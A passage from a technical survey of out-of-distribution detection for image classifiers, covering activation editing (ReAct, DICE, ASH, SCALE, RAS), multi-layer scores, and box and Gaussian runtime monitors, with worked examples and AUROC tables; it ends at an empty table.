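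The main assumption is that familiar features lie close to a flat subspace and unfamiliar ones do not, but near-OOD features often lie close to it too. In one comparison from *Unified Multi-Layer Subspace Modeling for Cross-Domain OOD Detection* (2026), the residual alone scored an AUROC of 94.4% on textures but 55.3% on the near-OOD set SSB-hard. ViM, which adds an energy term to the residual, scored 57.9% on SSB-hard, still below MSP's 68.3%. *Don't Replace, Complement* (2026) reports a milder version of this pattern, in which ViM beats MSP by 7.1 points on far-OOD sets and by 1.9 on near-OOD sets.

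Feature length can mislead ViM too. If an input's features shrink toward the origin o, the residual and all the logits approach zero, and the indicator approaches −log K. By the definition of α, the average score of the training images lies between −log K and 0. An unfamiliar image with very weak activations can therefore look at least as familiar as a typical training image. This may contribute to ViM's poor results on the SwinV2 networks, where Müller and Hein found that feature lengths vary widely. With the larger SwinV2-L, energy alone accepted 38.7% of NINCO images, while ViM, which adds the residual to it, accepted 55.3%.

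## Editing activations before the logits are computed

ViM adds information from the features to a score computed from the logits. Another group of methods edits either the features or the last layer's weights, recomputes the logits and applies a standard score to them, usually energy. If the edit turns the penultimate features u into ũ, the new logits are

z′ₖ = wₖ · ũ + bₖ

After the activations are edited, only the last linear layer has to run again. The edit helps detection if it lowers the logits of unfamiliar inputs more than those of familiar ones, or raises them less.

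### Four edits on one example

ReAct clips every feature at a ceiling c:

ũᵢ = min(uᵢ, c)

The ceiling is a percentile of the features on ID data, usually the 90th. For an ImageNet ResNet-50, this put c at 1.0.

DICE edits the last layer's weights and leaves the features alone. Sun and Li (2021), in *DICE*, measure how much feature i contributes to class k on average over the training data:

Vᵢₖ = average of wₖᵢuᵢ

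They keep the weights with the largest contributions and set the others to zero. On ImageNet, they dropped 70% of the weights.

ASH (activation shaping), from *Extremely Simple Activation Shaping for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Djurisic, Bozanic and colleagues, 2022), needs no training data. For each input, it sets to zero every feature below the p-th percentile of that input's own features. ASH-P makes no other change. ASH-B also gives all n surviving features the same value, Q/n, where Q is the sum of the features before pruning. ASH-S instead multiplies the survivors by exp(Q/Qₚ), where Qₚ is the sum of the survivors alone.

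SCALE, which Xu, Chen and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Scaling for Training Time and Post-hoc Out-of-distribution Detection Enhancement*, uses the same factor as ASH-S but prunes nothing:

ũ = exp(r) · u, where r = Q/Qₚ

Suppose a class has the weights (3, 2, 1, −1) and no offset. A familiar input with features (4, 3, 2, 1) and an unfamiliar one with features (3, 1, 8, 0) both get a logit of 19. The table shows the result of each edit for both inputs. ReAct caps each feature at 5, DICE keeps half of the weights, chosen using average training features of (3, 2, 1, 1), and ASH keeps half of the features.

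| Edit | Familiar features | Logit | Unfamiliar features | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 19 | (3, 1, 8, 0) | 19 |
| ReAct | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 19 | (3, 1, 5, 0) | 16 |
| DICE, with weights (3, 2, 0, 0) | (4, 3, 2, 1) | 18 | (3, 1, 8, 0) | 11 |
| ASH-P | (4, 3, 0, 0) | 18 | (3, 0, 8, 0) | 17 |
| ASH-B | (5, 5, 0, 0) | 25 | (6, 0, 6, 0) | 24 |
| ASH-S | (16.7, 12.5, 0, 0) | 75.1 | (8.9, 0, 23.8, 0) | 50.6 |
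| SCALE | (16.7, 12.5, 8.3, 4.2) | 79.3 | (8.9, 3.0, 23.8, 0) | 56.6 |

The familiar input has Q = 10 and Qₚ = 7, so r is 1.43 and SCALE multiplies its features by 4.17. The unfamiliar input has Q = 12 and Qₚ = 11, which gives a factor of 2.98. SCALE therefore uses a larger factor for inputs whose total activation is spread over many features. Every edit works here because the unfamiliar input has one very large feature that normally contributes little to the class, which is not always true of real OOD inputs.

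### The case for clipping and masking

*ReAct* is motivated by a pattern in the penultimate layer of a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet. The units' average activations were nearly equal on familiar images but varied widely between units on OOD images, where a few were far above the rest.

The theory behind ReAct models a familiar input's feature as a normal variable with mean μ and standard deviation σ, with negative values replaced by zero. Clipping then lowers its average by

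σφ(t) − (c − μ)(1 − Φ(t)), where t = (c − μ)/σ

and φ and Φ are the density and the cumulative distribution of the standard normal. OOD features follow a similar distribution with a larger spread and a longer right tail. With μ = 0.5 and c = 1, clipping lowers the average by 0.04 if σ is 0.5 and by 0.20 if σ is 1. If σ stays at 0.5 but the right half of the distribution is 1.4 times as wide, the reduction is 0.14. So clipping costs OOD inputs more, provided that they really have this larger spread or longer tail.

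The argument for the step from features to logits is weaker. It assumes that each class's weights add up to a positive number, on the grounds that adding the same constant to every weight leaves the probabilities unchanged. But adding a constant changes the energy score, which ReAct normally uses. ReAct still worked in experiments that did not require the weights to have a positive sum.

The mismatched batch-normalisation statistics described earlier are one plausible cause of the high activations. Correcting them raised the energy score's AUROC on plant photographs from 90.0% to 99.6%, compared with 96.2% for ReAct. But they can't be the only cause, because ReAct also helped networks with other kinds of normalisation. With weight normalisation, it raised the average AUROC from 87.6% to 93.8%.

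Sun and Li justify DICE by its effect on variance. A logit is a sum of contributions, one from each feature. If the contributions are independent, removing some of them reduces the logit's variance by the sum of their variances. Features that rarely matter for a class add little to its logit on ID images but can fire erratically on OOD images. Lower variance doesn't guarantee better separation, since the average logits of ID and OOD images could also move closer together. On CIFAR-100, the average gap between the top logits of ID and OOD images grew from 6.7 with all the weights to between 7.3 and 8.0 with some removed.

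DICE's performance depends heavily on which weights it removes. With 70% of the weights removed on ImageNet, DICE accepted 34.8% of OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. Removing the weights of smallest magnitude instead raised this to 52.8%. Removing weights at random raised it to 76.3%, which is worse than the energy score with no weights removed (58.4%). Sun and Li point out that pruning by magnitude keeps large negative weights, which can add noise.

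### Does pruning help, or only scaling?

On the ResNet-50 and four OOD sets used in *ReAct*, the energy score had an average AUROC of 86.2%. ReAct raised it to 93.0%, DICE to 90.8%, and both ASH-B and ASH-S to 95.1%. Djurisic and colleagues had no firm explanation for ASH's improvement. In an extreme variant, they pruned 65% of the features and replaced the rest with random numbers between 0 and 10. The AUROC was still 90.8%, which suggests that detection depends more on which features are high than on how high they are.

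Xu and colleagues explain ASH by separating its two steps. They assume that features follow a normal distribution with negative values set to zero, and that the ratio μ/σ is higher for familiar inputs. A simplified calculation, which ignores the effect of the zeros, shows why the ratio matters. The average of the values above the p-th percentile of a normal distribution is μ + C(p)σ, where C(p) depends only on p. The share of the total that these values hold is then

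Qₚ/Q ≈ (1 − p)(1 + C(p) · σ/μ)

A higher μ/σ lowers this share and so raises r. At the 85th percentile, C(p) is about 1.55, so r is 4.4 for an input with μ/σ = 3 and 3.8 for one with μ/σ = 2. SCALE would multiply their features by about 81 and 43, respectively.

The same inequality implies that pruning hurts detection. If the top features hold a smaller share of the total activation for familiar inputs than for OOD inputs, pruning removes a larger share from the familiar ones. Xu and colleagues found that pruning alone lowered AUROC steadily as p increased, while scaling alone raised it until p reached the 85th percentile.

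In other measurements, however, pruning improved detection. ASH-P beat plain energy in the original ASH tests (89.0% against 86.2%), and Guglielmo and Masana found a smaller gain on OpenOOD's ResNet-50 (85.4% against 84.0%). The evidence for the normal distribution is also weak, because it comes from a goodness-of-fit test whose average p-values were above 0.05, which means only that the test usually failed to rule the distribution out.

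SCALE outperformed ASH-S in tests by Xu and colleagues. On the ImageNet ResNet-50, its AUROC on near-OOD inputs was 81.4%, compared with 79.6% for ASH-S, and both methods reached 96.5% on far-OOD inputs.

SCALE also has an advantage in classification accuracy. Multiplying all the features by one number preserves the order of the products wₖ · u, so the predicted class stays the same unless the top classes are close enough for the offsets bₖ to change their order. Measured accuracy was 76.2% with and without SCALE, and 75.5% with ASH-S. With any of these methods, an operator can avoid losing accuracy by using the edited logits for detection and the original ones for prediction.

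### Where the assumptions fail

Guglielmo and Masana measured μ/σ in OpenOOD's four standard settings and found that SCALE's condition fails in three of them. In those three, the top features hold a larger share of the total on familiar inputs than on OOD inputs at most percentiles, the reverse of what the theory requires.

SCALE can work even when the condition does not hold. It beat plain energy in three of the four settings, so it must have helped in at least two where the condition fails, possibly because the operator chooses p and the inequality can still hold at the chosen percentile. The theory describes one situation in which scaling works, but it is a poor guide to when scaling will work.

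Negative activations cause a more basic problem because they make r depend on how the positive and negative features happen to balance. A ReLU before the last layer makes every feature zero or positive, so Qₚ can't exceed Q and r is at least 1. Vision transformers and newer convolutional networks such as ConvNeXt have no such ReLU. The features (4, 1, −2, −3) have the same magnitudes as those of the familiar input in the worked example, but they add up to zero, so r = 0/5 = 0 and SCALE multiplies them by 1 instead of 4.17. A slightly lower total would make r negative.

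The table gives average AUROC on OpenOOD's near-OOD and far-OOD sets, in per cent. RAS is Guglielmo and Masana's own method, described below.

| ID data and network | Energy | ReAct | DICE | ASH-S | SCALE | RAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 90.0 | 89.3 | 82.3 | 82.9 | 85.2 | 90.2 |
| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 80.5 | 79.8 | 81.5 | 81.3 | 82.1 |
| ImageNet-200, ResNet-18 | 87.5 | 88.1 | 87.2 | 90.5 | 90.3 | 89.5 |
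| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 84.0 | 87.2 | 83.8 | 89.7 | 90.4 | 86.6 |
| ImageNet, EfficientNet-B0 | 76.8 | 84.3 | 43.3 | 56.2 | 59.1 | 83.8 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-T | 69.4 | 77.9 | 57.8 | 32.6 | 60.1 | 83.3 |
| ImageNet, ConvNeXt-B | 59.4 | 80.9 | 58.1 | 26.9 | 65.2 | 84.9 |
| ImageNet, ViT-B/16 | 72.4 | 79.1 | 75.5 | 22.7 | 68.6 | 81.5 |

SCALE is the best method on the ResNet-50, the network used for ImageNet in its paper, but falls to 60.1% on ConvNeXt-T. ASH-S drops from 89.7% to 22.7% on ViT-B/16, where it usually ranks OOD images as more familiar than ImageNet images. This is far worse than chance (50%), though *CORE* (2026) describes ASH as near chance on vision transformers.

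ReAct assumes that OOD inputs have higher top features than in-distribution inputs, which does not hold for every network. Guglielmo and Masana sorted each input's features by size and compared the two groups' averages at each rank. The top features were higher for OOD inputs on the ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, but lower on the ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, where ReAct did slightly worse than the plain energy score.

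### Repairing the ratio

Kim, Yoon and Jin (2026), in *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, confirm the failure on a partly different set of ImageNet networks. In their tests, SCALE scores 90.2% on the ResNet-50, 68.3% on ViT-B/16 and 50.8% on EfficientNet-B1. They found that on several networks without a final ReLU, OOD inputs have more extreme features in both directions, so they compute Q and Qₚ from absolute values. For the features (4, 1, −2, −3), this restores r to 10/7, or about 1.43.

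The change raised SCALE's AUROC to 81.6% on ViT-B/16 and 80.9% on EfficientNet-B1. On DeiT3-B, another vision transformer, AUROC stayed at 80.5%. An earlier fix, which sets negative features to zero before computing the ratio, did worse on all seven networks with negative features.

Kim and colleagues then reduce r for inputs with mixed evidence for the predicted class. Some products of weight and feature raise the top logit and others lower it. A is the share of the products' total absolute size that comes from those that lower it. The scaling exponent becomes r − λA, where λ is a hyperparameter. The full method averaged 85.8% over ten ImageNet networks, compared with 71.3% for SCALE and 82.1% for ReAct. It needs no training data, but it did worse than several simpler methods on CIFAR-100.

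*AdaSCALE* (Regmi, 2025) keeps the signed ratio but varies the percentile for each input. The detector slightly changes a few unimportant pixels, runs the image through the network again, and adds up how much the highest features moved. They move more on OOD images, so a large shift leads to weaker scaling. As few as ten ID images are enough to calibrate the shift. In Guglielmo and Masana's tests, one version reached 91.6% on the ResNet-50 and 82.4% on ViT-B/16. The extra passes through the network require considerably more compute than SCALE.

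Scaling can also miss inputs that a distance score detects. *Activation Subspaces for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) combines an activation-shaping score with a distance score. The shaping score did well on plants and scenes but less well on textures, where the distance score compensated, much as ViM's residual does.

### Tuning with OOD examples

ReAct, DICE, ASH and SCALE each require choosing a percentile or a share of weights, and that choice can determine whether the method helps. ReAct's average AUROC on the ResNet-50 was 93.0% with the ceiling at the 90th percentile and 74.1% at the 65th, well below plain energy. For ASH-B, pruning 65% of the features gave 95.1% on the ResNet-50. On a DenseNet-121, pruning 65% gave 87.4%, just under energy's 87.7%, while pruning 90% gave 93.3%.

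An operator with no OOD examples can't detect such a failure in advance. *ReAct* selected its percentile using images of Gaussian noise, which anyone can generate. Xu and colleagues used OpenOOD's validation set of real OOD images to confirm SCALE's 85th percentile. Guglielmo and Masana tuned the earlier methods on held-out OOD data for their comparison, so the figures in the table show how these methods perform when tuned with data that an operator may not have.

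### RAS: imposing an average profile

RAS (Ranked Activation Shift) removes both the percentile and the ratio. Setup sorts the features of each ID image from largest to smallest and averages them rank by rank. This gives a profile μ, whose first entry is the average largest feature, the second the average second-largest, and so on. For a new input, the detector then takes three steps:

1. Rank the input's features by size.
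2. Replace the largest feature with μ₁, the second-largest with μ₂, and so on, leaving each in its original position.
3. Recompute the logits and the energy.

With the profile (5, 3, 2, 1), the familiar input in the worked example becomes (5, 3, 2, 1), with a logit of 22. The unfamiliar input becomes (3, 2, 5, 1), with a logit of 17.

After this edit, every input has the same set of values, and only their order differs. RAS therefore discards the length of the feature vector and the ratio that SCALE relies on. It still works, which fits the ASH experiment with random values, where the choice of surviving features carried much of the information. The signs of the features don't matter, since sorting works equally well on negative numbers.

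RAS stores one number per feature and has no setting to tune. It needs ID data, but the images can be unlabelled and need not come from the training set. A few images were enough to improve on the plain energy score.

Guglielmo and Masana say RAS beats every other editing method in all but one of the eight settings. This is true for FPR95, where RAS does worse only on the ResNet-50 (40.9%, against 34.0% for SCALE). In AUROC, it also does worse than ASH-S and SCALE on ImageNet-200 and worse than ReAct on EfficientNet-B0. AdaSCALE had a higher AUROC than RAS in seven of the eight settings, although RAS had a lower FPR95 in six.

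The large gains on newer networks are partly due to energy's poor performance there. Energy scored 72.4% on ViT-B/16 and 59.4% on ConvNeXt-B, while RAS scored 81.5% and 84.9%. But MSP, with no editing, scored 80.6% and 80.3% in Kim and colleagues' tests, so RAS improved on it by only 0.9 and 4.6 percentage points.

RAS hardly affects classification accuracy. The largest change was on ImageNet-200, from 86.4% to 86.2%, and ViT-B/16's accuracy did not change. RAS also improved the Mahalanobis detector more than dividing features by their length did on all five networks tested. However, combining RAS with ViM on the ImageNet ResNet-50 lowered AUROC from 84.3% to 82.5%.

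### Why RAS works

ReAct only lowers features, while ASH-S and SCALE raise the ones they keep. Guglielmo and Masana tested lowering and raising separately by applying RAS only to features above the profile or only to those below it. The table shows the change in average AUROC relative to energy, in percentage points.

| | Lowering only | Raising only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | +1.5 | +0.1 | +0.2 |
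| CIFAR-100 | +1.2 | +0.9 | +1.5 |
| ImageNet-200 | +1.0 | +1.9 | +2.5 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | +2.0 | +2.2 | +2.9 |

Raising and lowering activations each help on average, and doing both works best except on CIFAR-10, where lowering alone is clearly better. The CIFAR-10 losses come from images of digits, where full RAS reduced AUROC by 2.0 points on MNIST and 3.0 on house numbers.

Guglielmo and Masana credit the improvement to reduced variance, and their ImageNet figures support this. Negative energy averaged 17.2 on familiar images and 12.3 on OOD images before the edit, and 16.9 and 12.6 after it, so the averages moved slightly closer together. But the standard deviation fell from 4.4 to 3.1 on familiar images and from 2.5 to 1.9 on OOD images. Divided by the average of the two standard deviations, the gap grew from about 1.4 to 1.7. Sun and Li proposed the same mechanism for DICE, which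 removes weights rather than editing activations.

RAS performs worse when the familiar images include corrupted and restyled ones. In OpenOOD's full-spectrum test on ImageNet, which counts such images as familiar, its average AUROC was 70.3%, above energy's 66.7% but below ReAct's 73.6% and ASH's 76.3%.

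## Reading several layers instead of the last one

Apart from the batch-normalisation indicators, most of the detectors described so far use only the penultimate features or the logits. By that point a classifier has discarded much of the information that doesn't help tell its classes apart, which may include whatever makes an input unusual. For example, a network that only has to distinguish trucks from birds can ignore the grain of a photograph, even though the grain might show that the camera is faulty.

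In a convolutional network, a unit in an early layer depends on a small patch of the image, while a unit in a late layer depends on much more of it. Early layers therefore respond mainly to edges, colours and fine textures (Yahiaoui, Daniel and colleagues, 2026, *Bounding Box Anomaly Scoring for simple and efficient Out-of-Distribution detection*), and late layers respond to larger structures and class differences. Transformers show a similar progression. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) matched the layers of a CLIP transformer to descriptive words. Words for colours and textures were most common in layers 2 to 5, and words for objects and activities in layers 9 to 12.

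Adding a layer can still make a detector worse. Suppose one layer's indicator is normally distributed, with a mean of 0 on ID inputs, a mean of 2 on OOD inputs, and a standard deviation of 1 on both. The detector averages this indicator with one from a second layer, which has the same standard deviation.

| Second layer | Gap between the averages | Standard deviation | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 | 92% |
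| Gap of 1.5, independent fluctuations | 1.75 | 0.71 | 96% |
| Gap of 1.5, identical fluctuations | 1.75 | 1 | 89% |
| Gap of 0.2, independent fluctuations | 1.1 | 0.71 | 86% |

Adding a second layer helps if it separates in-distribution from out-of-distribution inputs reasonably well and makes different mistakes from the first. Otherwise, combining the two is less accurate than using the better layer alone.

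### Gram matrices

The average activation of each channel doesn't show whether two channels are active in the same places. A Gram matrix does. If each row of a matrix F holds one channel's activations at every position in the image, the Gram matrix is

G = F Fᵀ

and its entry Gᵢⱼ is the sum, over all positions, of channel i's activation times channel j's. Take one channel with the activations (1, 0, 1, 0) at four positions. A second channel with the same activations gives an entry of 2, but one with (0, 1, 0, 1) gives 0, although all these channels have the same average.

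A detector can store the range of each entry in a layer's Gram matrix over the training images of each class, then add up how far a new input's entries fall outside those ranges, layer by layer. Higher-order versions first raise the activations to a power, which gives the strongest ones more weight. The Gram matrix of a layer with 512 channels has 131,328 distinct entries. In *A Functional Data Perspective and Baseline On Multi-Layer Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Dadalto, Colombo and colleagues (2023) note that the method also needs layers whose output is a matrix rather than a single vector.

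### Mahalanobis distances with learned weights

The best result in Lee and colleagues' Mahalanobis paper came from combining several layers. The detector computes a distance M_ℓ(x) at each layer ℓ and adds them up with weights:

indicator = Σ_ℓ α_ℓ M_ℓ(x)

A linear classifier learns the weights α_ℓ from ID inputs and example OOD inputs. Dadalto and colleagues object that these weights suit the kind of OOD input in the examples, so the detector may miss other kinds. For instance, if the examples are images of random noise, the classifier will probably give early layers large weights, which may not help detect an unfamiliar species of bird.

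OpenOOD results suggest this is a real problem. Yahiaoui and colleagues list scores for an ensemble variant of Lee and colleagues' detector, which presumably combines the layers this way. Its AUROC was lower than the single-layer version's in seven of eight comparisons and equal in the eighth. With CIFAR-10 as the in-distribution data, the ensemble scored 60.4% on near-OOD inputs, compared with 84.2% for the single-layer version.

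### The path of scores through depth

Dadalto and colleagues combine layers without any OOD examples. They treat the scores from successive layers as a curve, or trajectory, and compare it with the average curve of the training images. The method has four steps:

1. At every layer, including the logits, compute the mean feature vector of each class on the training data.
2. For a new input, project its features at each layer onto every class mean, which gives the length of the features times the cosine of the angle between the two vectors. Average these projections, weighting each class by its softmax probability. This leaves one number per layer.
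3. Divide each number by the largest value at that layer in the training data.
4. Multiply each result by the training average for the same layer, add up the products, and flip the sign.

The last step makes the score a weighted sum, so it is less sensitive to the curve's shape than the name suggests. Suppose the average training curve is (0.4, 0.5, 0.8). An input with that same curve gets −(0.16 + 0.25 + 0.64) = −1.05. An input with (0.9, 0.9, 0.3), which falls where the average curve rises, also gets −1.05. Reordering the layers the same way in both curves would also leave the score unchanged.

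The table shows AUROC, in per cent, for a DenseNet-121 trained on ImageNet. The last three rows combine the same layer scores in different ways.

| | Plants | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate layer only | 95.2 | 90.0 | 86.0 | 90.7 | 90.5 |
| Trajectory score | 92.8 | 92.1 | 87.3 | 97.5 | 92.4 |
| One-class support vector machine | 89.0 | 85.0 | 78.6 | 95.7 | 87.0 |
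| Mahalanobis distance between curves | 82.8 | 74.5 | 69.4 | 93.5 | 80.1 |

Every combination improves on textures and gets worse on plants. Dadalto and colleagues suggest that the standard anomaly detectors fail because the scores of successive layers depend on one another. Another possible reason is that a distance also penalises unusually high projections, whereas the trajectory score penalises only low ones.

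On a ResNet-50, the trajectory score averaged 94.5%, compared with 93.0% for ReAct and 90.9% for nearest neighbours. On a vision transformer it averaged 86.8%, while a Mahalanobis distance computed from the penultimate layer alone averaged 88.2%. Using Mahalanobis distances as the layer scores raised the trajectory result to 88.8%, only 0.6 points above the penultimate layer alone, so the other layers added little.

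### Prototype Fusion

Gul, Elmahallawy and colleagues (2026), in *Prototype Fusion*, use the angle between features and class means at several depths and ignore length. Their method reads the last three stages of a convolutional network. At each stage, it averages every channel over the image and scales the resulting vector to length 1. Setup does this for a set of labelled ID images and stores a normalised mean, or prototype, for each class. For a new input, the detector finds the highest cosine similarity to any prototype at each stage, and the indicator is

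1 − (1/3) · Σ_ℓ max_c cos(z_ℓ, p_ℓ,c)

where z_ℓ is the input's vector at stage ℓ and p_ℓ,c is the prototype of class c there. Between 5% and 10% of the training images were enough for good results.

On a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10, the highest similarities were close to 1 for ID images and mostly between 0.75 and 0.90 for OOD images. The gap was widest at the deepest stage, but using all three stages still worked better than using the penultimate layer alone on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. Weighting the stages equally worked better than favouring any one of them. This matches the second row of the opening table, where a weaker layer helps because its errors are different.

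The comparison with other detectors is harder to interpret. With Prototype Fusion, the ResNet-18 averaged 95.0% AUROC over five OOD sets, compared with 90.8% for MSP. On an ImageNet ResNet-50, Gul and colleagues report 87.0% for Prototype Fusion, 50.3% for energy and 26.6% for ReAct. But Dadalto and colleagues measured 87.0% for energy and 93.0% for ReAct with the same architecture and the same four OOD datasets. Either the trained weights differ a lot or something went wrong with Gul and colleagues' baselines, so the large margins are weak evidence. On a RegNet, ReAct worked normally and scored 92.9%, compared with 89.4% for Prototype Fusion.

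### Box and Gaussian monitors

A box monitor checks whether activations stay within the ranges that occurred in training. Thomas Henzinger and colleagues introduced the method in 2020 for a single layer, usually the penultimate one. During setup, the monitor clusters the activations from each class's training images and records every neuron's minimum and maximum in each cluster. The ranges for each cluster form a box. At run time, the monitor raises an alarm if an input's activations fall outside all the boxes of the predicted class. An operator can enlarge the boxes to reduce false alarms.

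The clusters matter because a single box can contain a lot of empty space. Suppose a layer has two neurons, and the training images of one class produce the activations (1, 5), (2, 6), (5, 1) and (6, 2). A single box around all four points accepts any values from 1 to 6, including (6, 6). Using one box for the first two points and another for the last two would reject (6, 6).

A single extreme training image can stretch a box. The Gaussian monitor avoids this by fitting a normal distribution to each neuron for each class and accepting only the central 95% of values. With 64 independent neurons, there is only a 4% chance that all of them fall inside their ranges, so the monitor counts those that do and raises an alarm if there are too few. It treats each neuron separately, so it has the same problem with (6, 6) as the single box.

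*Gaussian-Based and Outside-the-Box Runtime Monitoring Join Forces* (Hashemi, Křetínský and colleagues, 2024) combines the two methods by clustering the features and then computing Gaussian ranges within each cluster. The results depend on what the monitor is meant to detect.

### Unfamiliar inputs and inputs the model gets wrong

An operator of a safety-critical system mainly wants to know when the network's answer is wrong. An input is *out of model scope* if the network gets it wrong, whether or not it resembles the training data. A blurry photograph of a dog is unlike the training data, but it is within scope if the network still labels it "dog". If the network labels a sharp photograph of a husky "malamute", the photograph is out of scope even though it resembles the training data. An image of a class the network never learned is both unlike the training data and out of scope, because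 every label the network can give it is wrong.

Hashemi and colleagues test their monitors on out-of-scope inputs, leaving out unfamiliar images that the network classified correctly. They set the thresholds so the monitors accept 90% of correctly classified in-distribution images. The table shows the percentage of wrong answers that each monitor caught for a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

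| | Errors on ID images | CIFAR-100 images | Traffic signs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate Gaussians, no clusters | 5.2 | 3 | 19 |
| Separate Gaussians, three clusters | 21.7 | 20 | 39 |
| Joint Gaussian, no clusters | 24.2 | 25 | 57 |
| Joint Gaussian, three clusters | 16.2 | 21 | 43 |

Rejecting 10% of all inputs at random would catch 10% of the errors, so the unclustered monitor with separate Gaussians was almost useless on the network's own mistakes. Clustering improved it greatly. A joint Gaussian over all the neurons, the model behind the Mahalanobis distance, also describes how the neurons vary together. Without clusters, it did better still in these three tests, and clustering made it worse. No monitor caught more than a quarter of the network's errors on in-distribution images.

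Detection also depended on where the monitor read the neurons. The clustered Gaussian monitor caught 21.7% of these errors when it read the last hidden layer before the ReLU, but only 1.6% when it read the same layer after the ReLU. The ReLU sets all negative values to zero, which removes any differences among them. The monitor caught 11.8% when it read the previous hidden layer, also before the ReLU.

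Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) apply the distinction to aircraft landing in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*. Their network finds the runway in a camera image, and three monitors guard it:

- A check of the operating conditions uses the aircraft's own sensors. For example, the aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, with a roll of at most 10 degrees either way.
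- An OOD monitor looks at the image before the network does, and flags extreme values of brightness, saturation, entropy or the amount of edges.
- A box monitor reads the logits of the runway detector. Its boxes come only from training detections that matched a real runway.

They argue that any monitor that reads a network's activations or outputs should be classed with the box monitor as a detector of model errors. An abnormal activation may come from an unusual input or from the network processing an ordinary one incorrectly, and the monitor can't distinguish the two cases. On this view, researchers should judge most of the indicators covered so far by how many wrong answers they catch and how many correct ones they reject, rather than by how well they separate two datasets.

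### Box monitors across several layers

Yahiaoui and colleagues extend the box monitor to convolutional layers and replace its yes-or-no alarm with a score. Tracking every activation at every position would require a huge number of ranges, and moving an object slightly would change them all. Their method, BBAS, therefore reduces each channel to its minimum, its maximum and the fraction of positions where it is positive. It also includes the penultimate features, and divides every value except the fractions by the length of its vector.

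During setup, the method clusters the training images of each class using only the fractions, because clustering works poorly with very many variables. The number of clusters is the square root of the number of training images in the class, rounded down, so a class with 5,000 images gets 70. The method then records the range of every variable in each cluster. For a new input, the simplest score is the number of variables outside their range in the best-fitting cluster of the predicted class. An alternative adds up how far outside they are.

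Both versions depend on the predicted class, which is a problem when the network is unsure. BBAS can instead compute the score for every class and average the scores, weighted by the softmax probabilities. For an ImageNet-200 network, this raised the near-OOD AUROC of the distance version from 79.9% to 84.1%.

The study also varied the number of layers while keeping the rest of the method fixed. These are AUROC figures for ResNet-18s, in per cent:

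| Layers | CIFAR-10, far | CIFAR-10, near | CIFAR-100, far | CIFAR-100, near |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Penultimate only | 92.5 | 90.0 | 83.5 | 79.6 |
| Plus the last convolutional layer | 92.9 | 90.3 | 84.7 | 77.7 |
| Plus the last two | 94.5 | 90.7 | 88.0 | 77.5 |
| Plus the last three | 95.2 | 90.8 | 90.0 | 77.1 |
| Plus the last four | 95.5 | 90.7 | 89.9 | 76.2 |

Far-OOD detection improves by up to 6.5 points, while near-OOD detection hardly changes on CIFAR-10 and falls by 3.4 points on CIFAR-100. Yahiaoui and colleagues explain that near-OOD images have the same kinds of edges and textures as the training images, so the extra ranges add mostly noise.

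BBAS did particularly well on near-OOD inputs with vision transformers. One version scored 82.3% on a ViT-B/16 and 83.0% on a Swin-T, while the best of the other methods tested scored 80.1% and 79.0%. This result supports box monitors, but it doesn't show whether reading extra layers helps, because BBAS read only the last block's output on these networks.

### Seven vision backbones compared

Meza De la Jara and colleagues examined how much reading extra layers helps in different networks. They compared seven kinds of pretrained image network: supervised vision transformers, three that learn from images paired with text (CLIP, SigLIP 2 and Perception Encoder), and three that learn from images alone (DINOv2, MAE and MoCo v3). ImageNet was the ID dataset, and the OOD data were plants, two sets of scenes, and textures.

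They trained nothing new. For a classifier, they fed each layer's features into the existing last layer and took the maximum softmax probability (MSP). For CLIP and similar models, they used the existing projection into the space shared with text and took the equivalent score, called maximum concept matching (MCM).

The final layer was usually the best single layer, with a few exceptions such as layer 3 of DINOv2, which had a lower FPR95 (here the share of OOD inputs accepted). The test is somewhat unfair to early layers because a classifier's last layer is trained on penultimate features, so it may work poorly on earlier ones even if they contain useful information. The trajectory method and Prototype Fusion avoid this problem by computing separate class means for each layer.

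Next, they averaged the scores of every possible combination of layers that included the final one. The best results came from three to six layers, and longer combinations tended to add redundancy or noise. The benefit varied widely between models:

| Model | Effect of adding layers |
|---|---|
| Most CLIP models | Consistent improvement |
| MoCo v3, MAE | Moderate improvement |
| SigLIP 2, DINOv2 | Less reliable improvement |
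| Supervised vision transformers | Almost no change |
| CLIP ViT-L/14, Perception Encoder | Worse with long combinations |

Meza De la Jara and colleagues link CLIP's advantage to features that change a lot from layer to layer, while many of the layers still predict the same class for an image. In supervised transformers, neighbouring layers have more similar features, and the early layers spread their probability almost evenly over all classes. SigLIP 2 spreads its probability this evenly at every depth. These patterns fit the results, but the seven kinds of model differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't establish the cause.

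The paper also includes a proof that fusion helps, but part of it can't be right. The proposition is that averaging layers makes the gap between mean ID and OOD scores larger than in any single layer. But the gap after averaging is the average of the layers' gaps, which can't exceed the largest one. Averaging can help only by reducing the spread of the scores, as in the opening table.

### Choosing layers by entropy

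An operator without OOD data needs another way to choose the layers. The rule from Meza De la Jara and colleagues uses unlabelled ID images:

1. List all combinations of up to five layers that include the final one. A network with 12 layers has 562 of these.
2. For each combination, compute the averaged score of every ID image.
3. Sort the scores into a histogram and compute the entropy of the shares of images in its bins.
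4. Keep the combination with the lowest entropy.

Low entropy means that ID images get similar scores, which should leave more room for OOD images to stand out. But the rule doesn't measure whether they do, and a combination that gave every input the same score would have zero entropy and detect nothing. In practice, combinations with lower entropy tended to have a lower FPR95, and the rule beat several other heuristics. Choosing layers at random gave similar results on average, however, so the rule mainly protects against an unlucky choice, and much of the gain on CLIP seems to come from using several layers at all.

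The results for two CLIP models are below, with ImageNet as ID data. The figures are FPR95, in per cent.

| | Plants | Scenes (SUN) | Scenes (Places) | Textures | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
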